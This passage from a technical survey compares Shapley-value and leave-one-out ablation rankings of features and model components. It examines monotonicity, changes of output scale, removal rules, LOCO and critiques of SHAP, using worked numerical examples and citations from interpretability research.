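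With κ = 1, the guarantee is empty. Balkanski and colleagues give an example that divides the components into two halves. With 100 components, suppose a coalition's value is 1 point if it contains any component from the first half, plus another 100 if it contains any from the second. This function is monotone and submodular. The Shapley values are 0.02 in the first half and 2 in the second, but all the leave-one-out scores are zero. Measuring random coalitions of about half the components wouldn't help in practice, because almost every one contains components from both halves and has a value of 101.

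One exact copy of a useful component also makes κ equal to 1, so I expect the guarantee to be useful mainly for components that overlap little, which are already close to additive.

### Monotone models and monotone value functions

A model is monotone in a feature if raising that feature's value never lowers the output. This differs from monotonicity of v, which means that adding a feature to the set of those present never lowers v. A model that is monotone in every feature gives a monotone v if removing a feature means resetting it to a baseline value and no feature is below its baseline. If a feature is below its baseline, adding it can lower v even though the model is monotone.

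The two can also differ when v(S) is the average output over data points that match the input on the features in S. Sundararajan and Najmi use the model 100x + y, whose output rises with both features, and three equally likely data points, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The scores below follow from their data.

| Input (x, y) | Shapley, x | Shapley, y | Leave-one-out, x | Leave-one-out, y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
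| (1, 1) | 41.6 | −7.9 | 50 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 16.6 | 16.1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| (0, 1) | −58.2 | −8.2 | −50 | 0 |

For the input (1, 1), the expected output falls from 67.3 to 51 when only y = 1 is known, because x = 1 is less common among points with y = 1. So v is not monotone, and y has a negative Shapley value but a positive leave-one-out score. For the input (1, 0), Shapley and leave-one-out both rank x first by signed score, but leave-one-out ranks y first by magnitude.

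Sundararajan and Najmi object that the Shapley value of y falls when y rises from 0 to 1, which could mislead a user into thinking the model is not monotone. They call the property that fails here demand monotonicity.

A value function can also be monotone when the model is not. If v(S) is the variance that the inputs in S explain, as in the work of Owen and Prieur, then adding an input to S never lowers v(S), for any model.

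### Average importance in monotone models

For one class of monotone models, Shapley and ablation give each feature the same average importance. Karczmarz, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models*, consider n binary features with all 2ⁿ inputs equally likely. The model must be monotone in each feature, but it may rise with some and fall with others. For an input x, v(S) is the average output over all inputs that match x on S. The importance of feature i is the magnitude of its score, averaged over all inputs.

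Their theorem states that this importance is the same for any non-negative coalition weights that add up to 1 over the coalitions without i. The proof has three steps.

1. Half of the inputs that match x on S also match it on i, and the other half differ from it on i. The marginal contribution of i to S is therefore half the average of f(x′) − f(x′ with i flipped), over the inputs x′ that match x on S and i.
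2. Because the model is monotone, all these differences have the same sign for a given x. Nothing cancels, so the magnitude of the weighted average equals the weighted average of the magnitudes.
3. Averaging over all x counts every x′ equally often. Each coalition S therefore gives the same result, and the weights, which add up to 1, drop out.

What remains is half the average change in output when feature i flips:

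importance of i = ½ · average over x of |f(x) − f(x with i flipped)|

Karczmarz and colleagues apply the theorem to Shapley and Banzhaf values, but the proof also covers leave-one-out. Leave-one-out puts all its weight on the one coalition of size n−1 that lacks i, so its weights add up to 1. A direct calculation gives the same result. Removing i from the full input replaces f(x) with the average of f(x) and f(x with i flipped), so the leave-one-out score is half the difference between those two values.

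The theorem does not apply to individual inputs. For example, in f = x₁x₂ + 0.9x₃, feature x₃ has a score of 0.45 or −0.45 under both methods, and the scores of x₁ depend on x₂.

| x₁, x₂ | Shapley, x₁ | Leave-one-out, x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | −0.375 | −0.5 |
| 0, 0 | −0.125 | 0 |
| Average magnitude | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When x₂ = 1, which is half the time, the two methods rank x₁ and x₃ differently by magnitude. Over all inputs, both methods give x₃ the larger value, 0.45 compared with 0.25 for x₁.

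The same reasoning applies when the inputs aren't uniformly distributed. If the features are independent and feature i equals 1 with probability p_i, it gives 2p_i(1−p_i) times the average change, again whatever the weights. Independence does matter, as the model 100x + y with its three data points shows. There, the average magnitude for y is 10.7 under Shapley and 0.33 under leave-one-out.

Monotonicity also matters. Let f be 0.8x₃, plus 1 when x₁ and x₂ differ, with all inputs equally likely. The average magnitude of x₁'s attribution is 0.25 under Shapley and 0.5 under leave-one-out, while x₃'s is 0.4 under both, so the global ranking of x₁ and x₃ reverses.

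### Strong monotonicity

Strong monotonicity requires a scoring method to give component i at least as high a score under one value function as under another if every marginal contribution of i is at least as large under the first. According to *The Shapley group value* (2014), Young (1985) characterised the Shapley value by efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity. *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* (2008) gives a newer proof and defines monotone games separately.

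The axiom compares one component's scores under two value functions, so it doesn't restrict how a method orders two components under the same value function. It also doesn't require either value function to be monotone. Leave-one-out satisfies the axiom because a component's score is one of its marginal contributions. Every other semivalue satisfies it too, because the weights on marginal contributions are never negative. Of Young's three axioms, leave-one-out fails only efficiency.

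The names are easy to confuse, because some of these properties belong to value functions or models and others to scoring methods.

| Term | Applies to | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone | Value function | Adding a component never lowers the value |
| Monotone in a feature | Model | Raising the feature never moves the output in the wrong direction |
| Local monotonicity | Scoring method | A component at least as desirable as another never scores lower |
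| Demand monotonicity | Scoring method | If the model is non-decreasing in a feature, raising that feature never lowers its score |
| Strong monotonicity | Scoring method | Larger marginal contributions never give a component a lower score |

*Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) reports that Casajus and Huettner (2014) used a weak monotonicity axiom to characterise mixtures of the Shapley value and an equal split of v(N). Such a mixture shrinks all the differences between Shapley values by the same factor, so unless it is a pure equal split, it ranks the components exactly as the Shapley value does. Its ranking therefore agrees with the ablation ranking to the same extent.

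## Does agreement survive a change in the scale of the output?

The leave-one-out ranking lists the components by v(N without i), lowest first, because v(N) is the same for all of them. A strictly increasing rescaling of v preserves the order of its values, so it cannot change this ranking. It can change the Shapley ranking, which averages sibling gaps, because it can stretch some gaps more than others. A change of scale can therefore create or remove a disagreement between the two rankings.

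Interpretability researchers often change scale. A language model gives each possible next token a number called a logit, then converts the logits into probabilities. If an answer has probability p, its log-odds are log(p/(1−p)). *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) reports the effects of activation patching, which replaces a component's activations with those from another run, in both logits and probabilities. Logits make it easier to see which components push an answer down, since this is hard to see in probabilities once the answer's probability is near zero. Probabilities make it easier to compare models whose logits have different ranges. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures both whether the correct answer gets the highest logit of four options and a relative change in logits.

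Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise computing several metrics, because agreement among them is stronger evidence than any single metric. For leave-one-out on a single prompt, some of that agreement is automatic, because the probability of an answer, its logarithm and its log-odds all rise together and so must give the same signed ranking.

Rankings by magnitude are less robust to a change of scale. Suppose the full model gives an answer log-odds of 2, removing component i lowers them to 0, and removing component j raises them to 5. Component j has the larger effect in log-odds (3 against 2), but i has the larger effect in probability (0.38 against 0.11). This can happen only if some removals raise the output and others lower it.

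### Two games with the same order of coalitions

*On the Ordinal Invariance of Power Indices on Coalitional Games* pairs game w, the earlier example of a full reversal, with a second function, called game v here, that puts the eight coalitions in the same order.

| Coalition | abc | ab | ac | bc | c | b | a | empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game v | 9 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
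| Game w | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The scores are as follows.

| Component | Shapley, v | Shapley, w | Leave-one-out, v | Leave-one-out, w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 3 |
| b | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| c | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 1 |

Leave-one-out ranks the components in the order a, b, c in both games. The Shapley ranking is also a, b, c in game v, but the rescaling that produces game w reverses it to c, b, a.

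In game v, the sibling gap between a and b is −1 without c and +2 with c. In game w, it is −2 without c and +1 with c. The signs are the same in both games, but the average gap changes from +0.5 to −0.5, which reverses the order of a and b. The paper states this reversal for the Banzhaf value, but it also holds for the Shapley value, because the two values always give the same order when there are three components.

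The coalition-ablation ranking also changes. The order of a and b reverses at a keep-probability of 1/3 in game v and 2/3 in game w, so removing half of the components would give opposite rankings in the two games.

### From log-odds to probability

The same thing can happen with the usual conversion from log-odds to probability. The next table compares i and j alone and in the presence of a third component, k. The first four columns of numbers are log-odds, and the last four are differences between the scores of i and j.

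| Case | i | j | i, k | j, k | Shapley, log-odds | Leave-one-out, log-odds | Shapley, probability | Leave-one-out, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 6 | 3 | +0.5 | +3 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| 2 | −6 | −3 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | +2 | +0.21 | +0.46 |

The two scores agree in log-odds but not in probability in case 1, and the reverse is true in case 2. A change in log-odds hardly affects the probability when the log-odds are far from zero, so converting to probability shrinks the gap with k present in case 1 and the gap without k in case 2. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting value.

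The summary plots in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) order a model's most important features differently for log-odds and for probability. The paper attributes the difference to the non-linear mapping between the two.

### Orders that survive every rescaling

A value function is stable for a score if every function that orders the coalitions the same way also gives the same component ranking. *On the Ordinal Invariance of Power Indices on Coalitional Games* proves that value functions with only two distinct values are stable for all semivalues, because any rescaling that preserves their order multiplies them by a positive constant and adds another constant. For example, scoring answers as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1 doesn't change the component ranking.

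Three output values are enough to make the Shapley ranking depend on the scale. Suppose graders give 0 points for a wrong answer, 1 for a partly right one and α for a right one, with α above 1. Agents b and c each produce a partly right answer alone and do no better together. Agent a produces a wrong answer alone but a right one with b, c or both. The Shapley value of a minus that of b is (α − 2)/2, so b ranks above a if a right answer earns 1.5 points but below a if it earns 3. Leave-one-out always ranks a first, because a scores α − 1 and the other two score 0.

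Desirability guarantees a stable order because it depends only on which set has the higher value when two sets are identical except that one contains i and the other contains j. If i is at least as desirable as j on one scale, it is on every scale. The milder version of responsiveness mentioned earlier is also unaffected by scale, so when it holds, every regular semivalue ranks the components by the value each has on its own, whatever the scale.

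Desirability is sufficient but not necessary for component i to rank at least as high as component j on every scale. For the Banzhaf value, the exact test compares two lists, each sorted from lowest to highest. The first contains the values of all coalitions that include i but not j, and the second contains the values of all coalitions that include j but not i. Component i ranks at least as high as j on every scale if and only if each entry in the first list is at least as large as the entry at the same position in the second.

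The test works because the Banzhaf difference is proportional to the sum of i's list minus the sum of j's, so the entries can be paired in any way. If i's entry is at least as large as j's at every position, that remains true after any rescaling. If i's entry is smaller at some position, a rescaling with a large enough jump between the two entries puts j ahead. In game v, a's list is 1 and 6, and b's is 2 and 4. Component a has the smaller first entry and the larger second one, so the order of a and b depends on the scale.

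The Shapley value needs a weighted version because it doesn't count all sibling gaps equally. For any level t, we can define a yes-or-no game in which a coalition wins if its value is at least t. The original value function is a sum of these games, each multiplied by the size of the step between two consecutive values. Rescaling changes the step sizes but not which coalitions win. Component i therefore ranks at least as high as j on every scale exactly when its Shapley value is at least as high as j's in every such game.

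Each set S has weight 1/[(n−1) · C(n−2, |S|)]. A level passes the check if the total weight of the sets where S∪{i} wins and S∪{j} loses is at least as large as the total weight of the sets where S∪{j} wins and S∪{i} loses. The paper's theorem covers every regular semivalue, with q_k + q_(k+1) as the weight for a set of size k.

A stable order can also be a stable disagreement. The paper gives this example for the Banzhaf value:

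| Coalition | abc | ab | a | bc | ac | b | c | empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The sorted lists are 3 and 5 for a, and 2 and 4 for b, so the Banzhaf and Shapley values both rank a above b on every scale. But leave-one-out ranks b above a on every scale, because the output is 3 without b and 4 without a.

### Stretching the top or the bottom of the scale

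This disagreement persists under every rescaling only because the example's value function isn't monotone (adding c to a lowers the value from 5 to 3). For any monotone value function, some rescaling makes the Shapley ranking agree with the leave-one-out ranking on every pair of components that leave-one-out doesn't tie.

To see this, we can replace each value x with e^(λx), where λ is positive. When i and j are compared, the largest sibling sets are N without j and N without i. By monotonicity, N without j has a value at least as high as any other sibling set containing i, and N without i has a value at least as high as any other containing j. Suppose N without j has the higher value of the two, so leave-one-out ranks i first. As λ grows, the rescaled value of N without j outweighs all the others together, so the Shapley value also ranks i first. For game w, cubing the values is enough.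 The Shapley values of a, b and c become 288.5, 238 and 202.5, which matches the leave-one-out order.

Stretching the bottom of the scale has the opposite effect. Replacing each x with −e^(−λx) for large λ makes the lowest values dominate, and by monotonicity these belong to single components. The Shapley ranking then follows the components' standalone values. If standalone values and leave-one-out scores rank two components in opposite orders, the choice of scale can therefore produce either Shapley order.

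### Sums seen through a curve

One large class of value functions avoids this dependence. In this class, each component has a fixed weight, and the value of a coalition S is v(S) = f(sum of the weights in S), where f never decreases. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, call these monotonically transformed modular functions and study them because they make the Shapley ranking optimal for choosing training data.

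If T is the total weight of S, the sibling gap between i and j is

f(T + weight of i) − f(T + weight of j)

If i has the larger weight, no gap is negative, so i is at least as desirable as j. The Shapley value and leave-one-out therefore both rank components by weight, though they may tie components of different weight where f is flat. If f is strictly increasing, every gap between components of different weight is non-zero, so both rankings match the order of the weights exactly, including ties.

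A value function belongs to this class if some strictly increasing rescaling makes it additive. For example, the probability of an answer qualifies if each component adds a fixed amount to the answer's log-odds. The next table shows three components that add 3, 2 and 1 to log-odds that start at 0.

| Component | Both scores, log-odds | Shapley, probability | Leave-one-out, probability |
|---|---|---|---|
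| 1 | 3 | 0.226 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.176 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.095 | 0.004 |

Components interact strongly when the output is measured as a probability, because each component adds less when the answer is already likely. These interactions change the components' scores but not their ranking.

Heimersheim and Nanda give a reason to expect the effects of language model components to be roughly additive. Each component adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and the difference between two answers' logits is roughly a linear function of that total. They say most patching effects are additive in logits. But they also describe backup heads, which activate when another head fails, and cite a finding that the backup restores about 70 percent of the lost effect.

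Backup heads make the effects of heads non-additive in log-odds. Suppose a main head adds 4 to the log-odds, a backup adds 2.8 only if the main head is missing, and an independent head always adds 2. In log-odds, the Shapley values are 2.6 for the main head and 2 for the independent one, while the leave-one-out scores are 1.2 and 2, so the two rankings disagree. In probability, whether they agree depends on the prompt, because the prompt affects the log-odds when all three heads are missing. If those log-odds are −3, the main head's Shapley value is 17 percentage points higher than the independent head's, and the rankings still disagree. If they are −6, the independent head's Shapley value is higher by about half a point, and the rankings agree.

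Wang and colleagues show that, for a kernel classifier, the value function on a single validation example is a transformed sum. Each training example adds a weight that is positive or negative depending on its label and larger the more similar it is to the validation example. The sign of the total decides the prediction. If v(S) is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, f is a single step. Averaging over many validation examples usually produces a value function that is no longer a transformed sum, because a training example's weight differs from one validation example to another.

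### Saturation

If f flattens near the top, leave-one-out loses information that the Shapley value keeps. For example, three components might have weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, with the value of a coalition equal to its total weight, up to a cap.

| Cap | Shapley | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (never reached) | 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 |
| 1.4 | 0.68, 0.38, 0.33 | 0.3, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 | 0, 0, 0 |

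With a cap of 1, any two components reach the maximum, so removing one doesn't change the output. The Shapley value still separates the components because it includes their contributions to smaller coalitions. Lowering the cap produces ties but never a strict reversal.

Probability flattens out as it nears 1 but never becomes completely flat. In the earlier table with weights of 3, 2 and 1, the full model's probability is already 0.998, so the leave-one-out scores of the last two components differ by only about 1 percentage point. The exact scores rank the two correctly, but a measurement error of 1 point could reverse them. In log-odds, their scores differ by a full unit. Measures such as accuracy or the rank of the correct answer have completely flat stretches. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that such measures can make an important component look irrelevant because its removal doesn't cross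 a threshold, or give all the credit to the one component whose removal does.

### When a new metric is more than a new scale

The leave-one-out ranking is guaranteed to survive a change of scale only if every coalition's new value is the same increasing function of its old value. Averaging over prompts can break this condition. Suppose an answer has log-odds of 6 on one prompt and 1 on another. Removing component i lowers only the first, by 3, and removing component j lowers only the second, by 2. The average drop in log-odds is 1.5 for i and 1 for j, but the average drop in probability is 2 percentage points for i and 23 for j, so the ranking reverses.

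This helps to explain a result that seems to contradict the invariance. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, restored the attention heads of GPT-2 small one at a time while the model processed a corrupted sentence. The task was to name the recipient in sentences such as "John gave a book to Mary". They flagged heads whose effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean. When they measured effects by the logit difference between the two names, they flagged both heads known to hurt performance, but when they used the probability of the correct name, they missed one. That probability averaged only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no head could lower the average by more than 0.03. The cut-off was a drop of 0.027, and the missed head caused a drop of 0.022.

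Restoring one component also compares coalitions of a single size, so a strictly increasing rescaling could not change the order of the heads on one prompt. But it could change Zhang and Nanda's results, because they averaged over 500 prompts and used a cut-off that depends on the size of the effects as well as their order. The logit difference also isn't a function of the correct name's probability, which depends on the logits of all the other tokens too.

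A similar problem arises when removing a feature means averaging over its possible values. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) studies a logistic model with two independent, normally distributed features, and defines v(S) as the expected output when only the features in S are known. For probability, it converts each log-odds value before averaging, which gives a different result from converting the average log-odds.

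Suppose two features have means of zero, standard deviations of 2 and 1, and observed values of 1 and 1.1, and that the log-odds are their sum. In log-odds, the second feature ranks first. In probability, the expected output is about 0.70 given only the first feature and about 0.67 given only the second, because knowing the first leaves less uncertainty. The first feature therefore ranks first under both Shapley and leave-one-out. With two features the signed rankings always agree, so the change of scale changes both.

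Kumar and Chandran simulated a million inputs with these standard deviations. Switching the output from log-odds to probability changed which feature had the Shapley value of larger magnitude for 3.5 percent of inputs when the average log-odds were 0, and for 5.5 percent when they were 1. With standard deviations a hundred times smaller, these changes almost disappeared, because the conversion to probability is close to a straight line over such a short range.

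Replacing accuracy with F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, can change much more. On a test set with 10 positive and 90 negative cases, a model that always predicts "negative" has an accuracy of 90 percent and an F1 score of 0. A model that correctly labels 8 of the positives but mislabels 15 of the negatives has a lower accuracy, 83 percent, and a higher F1 score, 0.48. The two metrics order the models differently, so leave-one-out rankings based on them can also differ.

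*On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2025) compared rankings of training data under accuracy and F1 on eight datasets. Kendall's tau between the two Shapley rankings ranged from 0.95 on a breast cancer dataset to −0.47 on a credit dataset. Tau between the two Banzhaf rankings ranged from 0.99 to 0.40 and was higher than for Shapley on seven of the eight datasets. On the credit dataset, the tau values between any one ranking without ties and the two Shapley rankings can add up to at most 0.53, so no single ablation ranking could agree closely with both.

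## Does the way a component is removed matter?

A trained model needs a value for each of its inputs, so an experimenter who removes a feature has to put something in its place. The choice of replacement determines the value function, so whether the Shapley and leave-one-out rankings agree depends on the model, the data and the removal rule.

### Three ways to remove an input feature

Let f be the model and x the input whose output needs explaining. Sundararajan and Najmi define three value functions for a coalition S of features.

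| Removal rule | v(S) |
|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | The output when the features in S keep their values from x and the others take their values from one reference input, such as all zeros |
| Marginal average | The fixed-baseline output, averaged over reference inputs drawn at random from the data |
| Conditional average | The average output over inputs that match x on S |

The marginal and conditional averages are equal if the features are independent. Height and weight are not independent, so the marginal average may combine a tall person's height with a small child's weight. The conditional average uses only weights that occur at that height, so the height still carries information about the missing weight.

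### A linear model with correlated features

Let f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, where each feature is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Features x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9, and x₃ is independent of both. The input is (1, 1, 0.5), so the output is 2.5.

Because f is linear, marginal averaging replaces each missing feature with its mean, 0. Conditional averaging replaces a missing x₂ with 0.9 when x₁ = 1 is present, because the expected value of one feature given the other is 0.9 times the other's value. The coalition containing only x₁ then has the value 1 + 0.9 = 1.9.

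| Coalition | empty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 13 | 23 | 123 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Conditional | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

In the marginal row, each feature adds its own value to every coalition. In the conditional row, x₁ adds 1.9 if it joins before x₂ and 0.1 if it joins after. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so the Shapley value of x₁ is (1.9 + 0.1)/2 = 1. Its leave-one-out score is 2.5 − 2.4 = 0.1. The same numbers apply to x₂, and x₃ always adds 0.5.

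| Removal rule | Shapley (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Leave-one-out (x₁, x₂, x₃) |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1, 1, 0.5 | 1, 1, 0.5 |
| Conditional | 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 |

With conditional averaging, x₁ and x₂ tie for first by Shapley value, but x₃ ranks first by leave-one-out. The sibling gap between x₁ and x₃ is 1.9 − 0.5 = 1.4 without x₂ and 2 − 2.4 = −0.4 with it. The model only adds x₁ and x₂, but they have an interaction term of 2 − 1.9 − 1.9 = −1.8 because they are redundant in the data. If their correlation is ρ, their leave-one-out scores are each 1 − ρ, so the rankings reverse when ρ is above 0.5.

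Sarpong and Commey write that the marginal and conditional value functions give different Shapley values unless the features are independent. In this example the two agree despite the dependence, but only because x₁ and x₂ have the same value. The conditional Shapley value of x₁ is x₁ + ρ(x₁ − x₂)/2. At (1, 0.5, 0.5), x₁ and x₂ have conditional Shapley values of 1.225 and 0.275, compared with marginal values of 1 and 0.5. Feature x₂ therefore ranks below x₃ under the conditional value function instead of tying with it.

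### Different weights or different value functions

In a model with two features, changing only the value function can reverse the ranking. Let f = x₁, so the output doesn't depend on x₂, and let the features again have a correlation of 0.9. The input is (1, 2).

| Removal rule | Shapley (x₁, x₂) | Leave-one-out (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Conditional | 0.1, 0.9 | −0.8, 0 |

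The signed rankings agree within each row, as they always do with two components. But conditional Shapley values rank x₂ first, while zero ablation ranks x₁ first. The difference in removal rules causes the whole reversal, though someone who compared only those two rankings might attribute it to Shapley averaging.

With more features, conditional SHAP values and zero ablation differ in both their weights and their removal rule, so comparing their rankings mixes the two effects. Ranking by leave-one-out with conditional averaging separates the effects, because this third ranking differs from the SHAP ranking only in its weights and from the zero-ablation ranking only in its removal rule.

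Some existing methods already form matched pairs. The classification in *Explaining by Removing* includes these:

| Removal rule | Behaviour measured | Shapley method | Leave-one-out method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional average | One prediction | SHAP, conditional version | PredDiff |
| Conditional average | Error over a dataset | SAGE | Conditional permutation test |
| Retraining | Error over a dataset | SPVIM | LOCO |

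SHAP methods can use different value functions. KernelSHAP uses the marginal average. TreeSHAP uses a distribution derived from the decision tree's structure, and *Explaining by Removing* classifies the result as inconsistent with every data distribution.

### Removing an internal component

Researchers who study attention heads or neurons usually choose among three replacements. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Mean ablation uses its average output over a dataset, and resample ablation uses its output on another, randomly chosen input. The first two are fixed baselines. The third, averaged over many draws, is a marginal average. (Components in later layers recompute their outputs from the altered signal, so a component that is "present" still runs but may not produce its original output.)

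The choice of removal method can change both rankings. If a model adds up its heads' outputs, a head that outputs 5 on every prompt has a Shapley value and an ablation score of 5 under zero ablation, but both are 0 under mean ablation. This is because mean ablation leaves the head's average output in place and measures only the variation across prompts, whereas zero ablation removes the whole output.

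The way a component is removed can also determine whether the rankings agree. Suppose that on one input, heads a and b each output 2, later layers multiply these outputs, and head c adds 3 to the result. Over the dataset, the mean outputs are 1 for a, 1 for b and 0 for c.

| Removal rule | Shapley (a, b, c) | Leave-one-out (a, b, c) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 2, 2, 3 | 4, 4, 3 |
| Mean ablation | 1.5, 1.5, 3 | 2, 2, 3 |

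Under zero ablation, removing a or b reduces the product to zero, and the synergy reverses the ranking. Under mean ablation, removing either head only halves the product, and c ranks first on both measures. Resample ablation gives the same scores as mean ablation here if each removed head takes its output from a different prompt.

### Retraining without the feature

Statisticians often remove a feature by refitting the model without it. The feature's LOCO ("leave out covariates") score is the resulting rise in prediction error over a whole dataset, rather than for a single prediction. *Explaining by Removing* proves that retraining is equivalent to conditional averaging if each refitted model is the best possible one for its features. Correlation between features therefore affects LOCO scores much as it affects the conditional scores above.

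Suppose the outcome to predict is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ plus noise, with the same correlations as before, and v(S) is the variance that the best model on S explains. If x₁ enters before x₂, it adds 1.9² = 3.61 to v(S). If it enters after x₂, it adds only the variance in x₁ that x₂ cannot predict, 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The Shapley value of x₁ is the average of these two amounts.

| Feature | Shapley | LOCO | Normalised LOCO |
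|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.9 | 0.19 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1.9 | 0.19 | 1 |
| x₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column is the version that *Feature Importance* recommends. It divides the LOCO score by the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict. In a linear model this gives the squared coefficient, whatever the correlations, so all three features tie. In non-linear models correlation still distorts the normalised score, though often less.

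*Feature Importance* advises against Shapley values for general use, with a possible exception for computer experiments in which the user controls the distribution of the inputs. It argues that most of the submodels in the Shapley average predict badly, so it is unclear why their behaviour should matter. It also argues that a Shapley value of 7.2, for example, has no plain meaning, whereas a LOCO score is the loss of accuracy from dropping a feature. Finally, accurate Shapley estimates need a number of submodels proportional to the sample size, which can mean thousands of refits.

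The first objection is convincing for a model that will always have all its features. It is weaker if some features may be missing when the model is used, because the submodels then describe situations that can occur.

The paper also rejects the claim that Shapley values solve the problem of correlation. In its extreme example, all d features are exact copies of each other and only the first has a non-zero coefficient, β. Each feature has a LOCO score of 0 and a Shapley value of β²/d, which is close to 0 when d is large. Both methods rank all the features equally, so the rankings agree but don't identify the feature with the non-zero coefficient. The methods can diverge when correlations are less extreme. In two of the paper's four simulations, the Shapley value and LOCO score moved in opposite directions as the correlation rose.

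For correlated features, the paper suggests computing LOCO for a group, starting with one feature and adding the features most correlated with it. Another remedy is a "decorrelated" LOCO, which is the score a feature would have if it were independent of the others. Computing it requires predictions for combinations of values that hardly occur in the data, which made the score much too small in one simulation.

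### Realistic inputs or faithfulness to the model

The marginal average and the fixed baseline have the same weakness as decorrelated LOCO. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an image classifier that tends to label any picture with many random black pixels as a dog. If removing a pixel means turning it black, this tendency can strongly affect the explanation for a real picture of a dog. The paper also cites work by Slack and others, who obtained the explanations they wanted by changing a model's behaviour only on unrealistic inputs.

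*Explaining by Removing* favours the conditional average, arguing that it is the only removal rule consistent with the axioms of probability. Under this rule, if the model is optimal, v(S) measures the information that the features in S carry about the outcome.

Conditional Shapley values can be non-zero for features the model never uses. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and seven of its ten features had coefficients of zero. Those seven features had non-zero conditional Shapley values, but their fixed-baseline Shapley values were zero. An auditor could wrongly conclude from the conditional values that a model uses a protected attribute such as sex. *Explaining by Removing* presents the same behaviour as useful for detecting hidden bias, since a model can rely on a sensitive attribute through features correlated with it. The two positions are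 compatible because a model can compute its output without using an attribute directly and still have inputs that carry information about it.

Estimating the conditional average is also difficult. The obvious method averages the output over training examples that match x on S. If x is a training example and none of its values occurs in any other example, only x matches, so v(S) = f(x) for every non-empty S. With two or more features, all the Shapley values are then equal and all the leave-one-out scores are zero, so the two rankings agree on every pair but contain no information.

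Sundararajan and Najmi produced these identical Shapley values in the diabetes data by adding a tiny amount of noise. Averaging over nearby examples instead of exact matches avoids the problem, but their scores then depended on how close an example had to be to be included in the average. Training a second model to predict the output from partial inputs doesn't fully solve the problem either. Yeh and colleagues prove that the second model with the lowest possible training error reproduces the same averages over exact matches.

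They also show that even exact conditional averages can be manipulated by changing the model's behavior on unrealistic inputs. As an alternative, they propose a value function that accounts for both the model's output and how likely each input is.

### Is the averaging or the value function at fault?

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, call a feature irrelevant to a prediction if it belongs to no minimal set of features whose values guarantee that prediction. They prove that Shapley values can mislead about relevance in yes-or-no models with arbitrarily many features, and conclude that explanations should not be based on Shapley values. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, instead attribute these faults solely to the characteristic function, also called the value function.

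The example is a small decision tree that outputs 1 if x₁ = 1. If x₁ = 0, it outputs −1/2 when x₂ = 0 and 3/2 when x₂ = 1. All four inputs are equally likely, so the marginal and conditional averages coincide. For the input (1, 1), the average output is 3/4 with no features fixed, 1 with x₁ fixed, 5/4 with x₂ fixed and 1 with both fixed. The Shapley values are therefore 0 for x₁ and 1/4 for x₂, even though x₁ = 1 guarantees the output and x₂ is irrelevant.

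Létoffé and colleagues propose a value function that equals 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 if they do not. With this function, the Shapley values in the example become 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. In general, a feature's new Shapley value is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. The function is monotone because adding a feature can never undo a guarantee. As shown earlier, when a monotone value function takes only the values 0 and 1, Shapley and leave-one-out scores can disagree about whether two features tie, but they never rank two features in opposite orders.

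The drawback of the new scores is that they are NP-hard to compute even for some classes of logical circuits on which ordinary SHAP scores take polynomial time. A faster version sets v(S) to the probability that the prediction stays the same when the features outside S vary. In a test on six decision trees with 112 possible inputs in total, the standard SHAP tool scored an irrelevant feature higher in magnitude than a relevant one in 43 cases, and the faster version never did. The trees came from earlier work on this fault, so 43 in 112 does not estimate how often it occurs in ordinary models. Létoffé and colleagues also acknowledge that the faster version is not guaranteed to avoid misleading scores.

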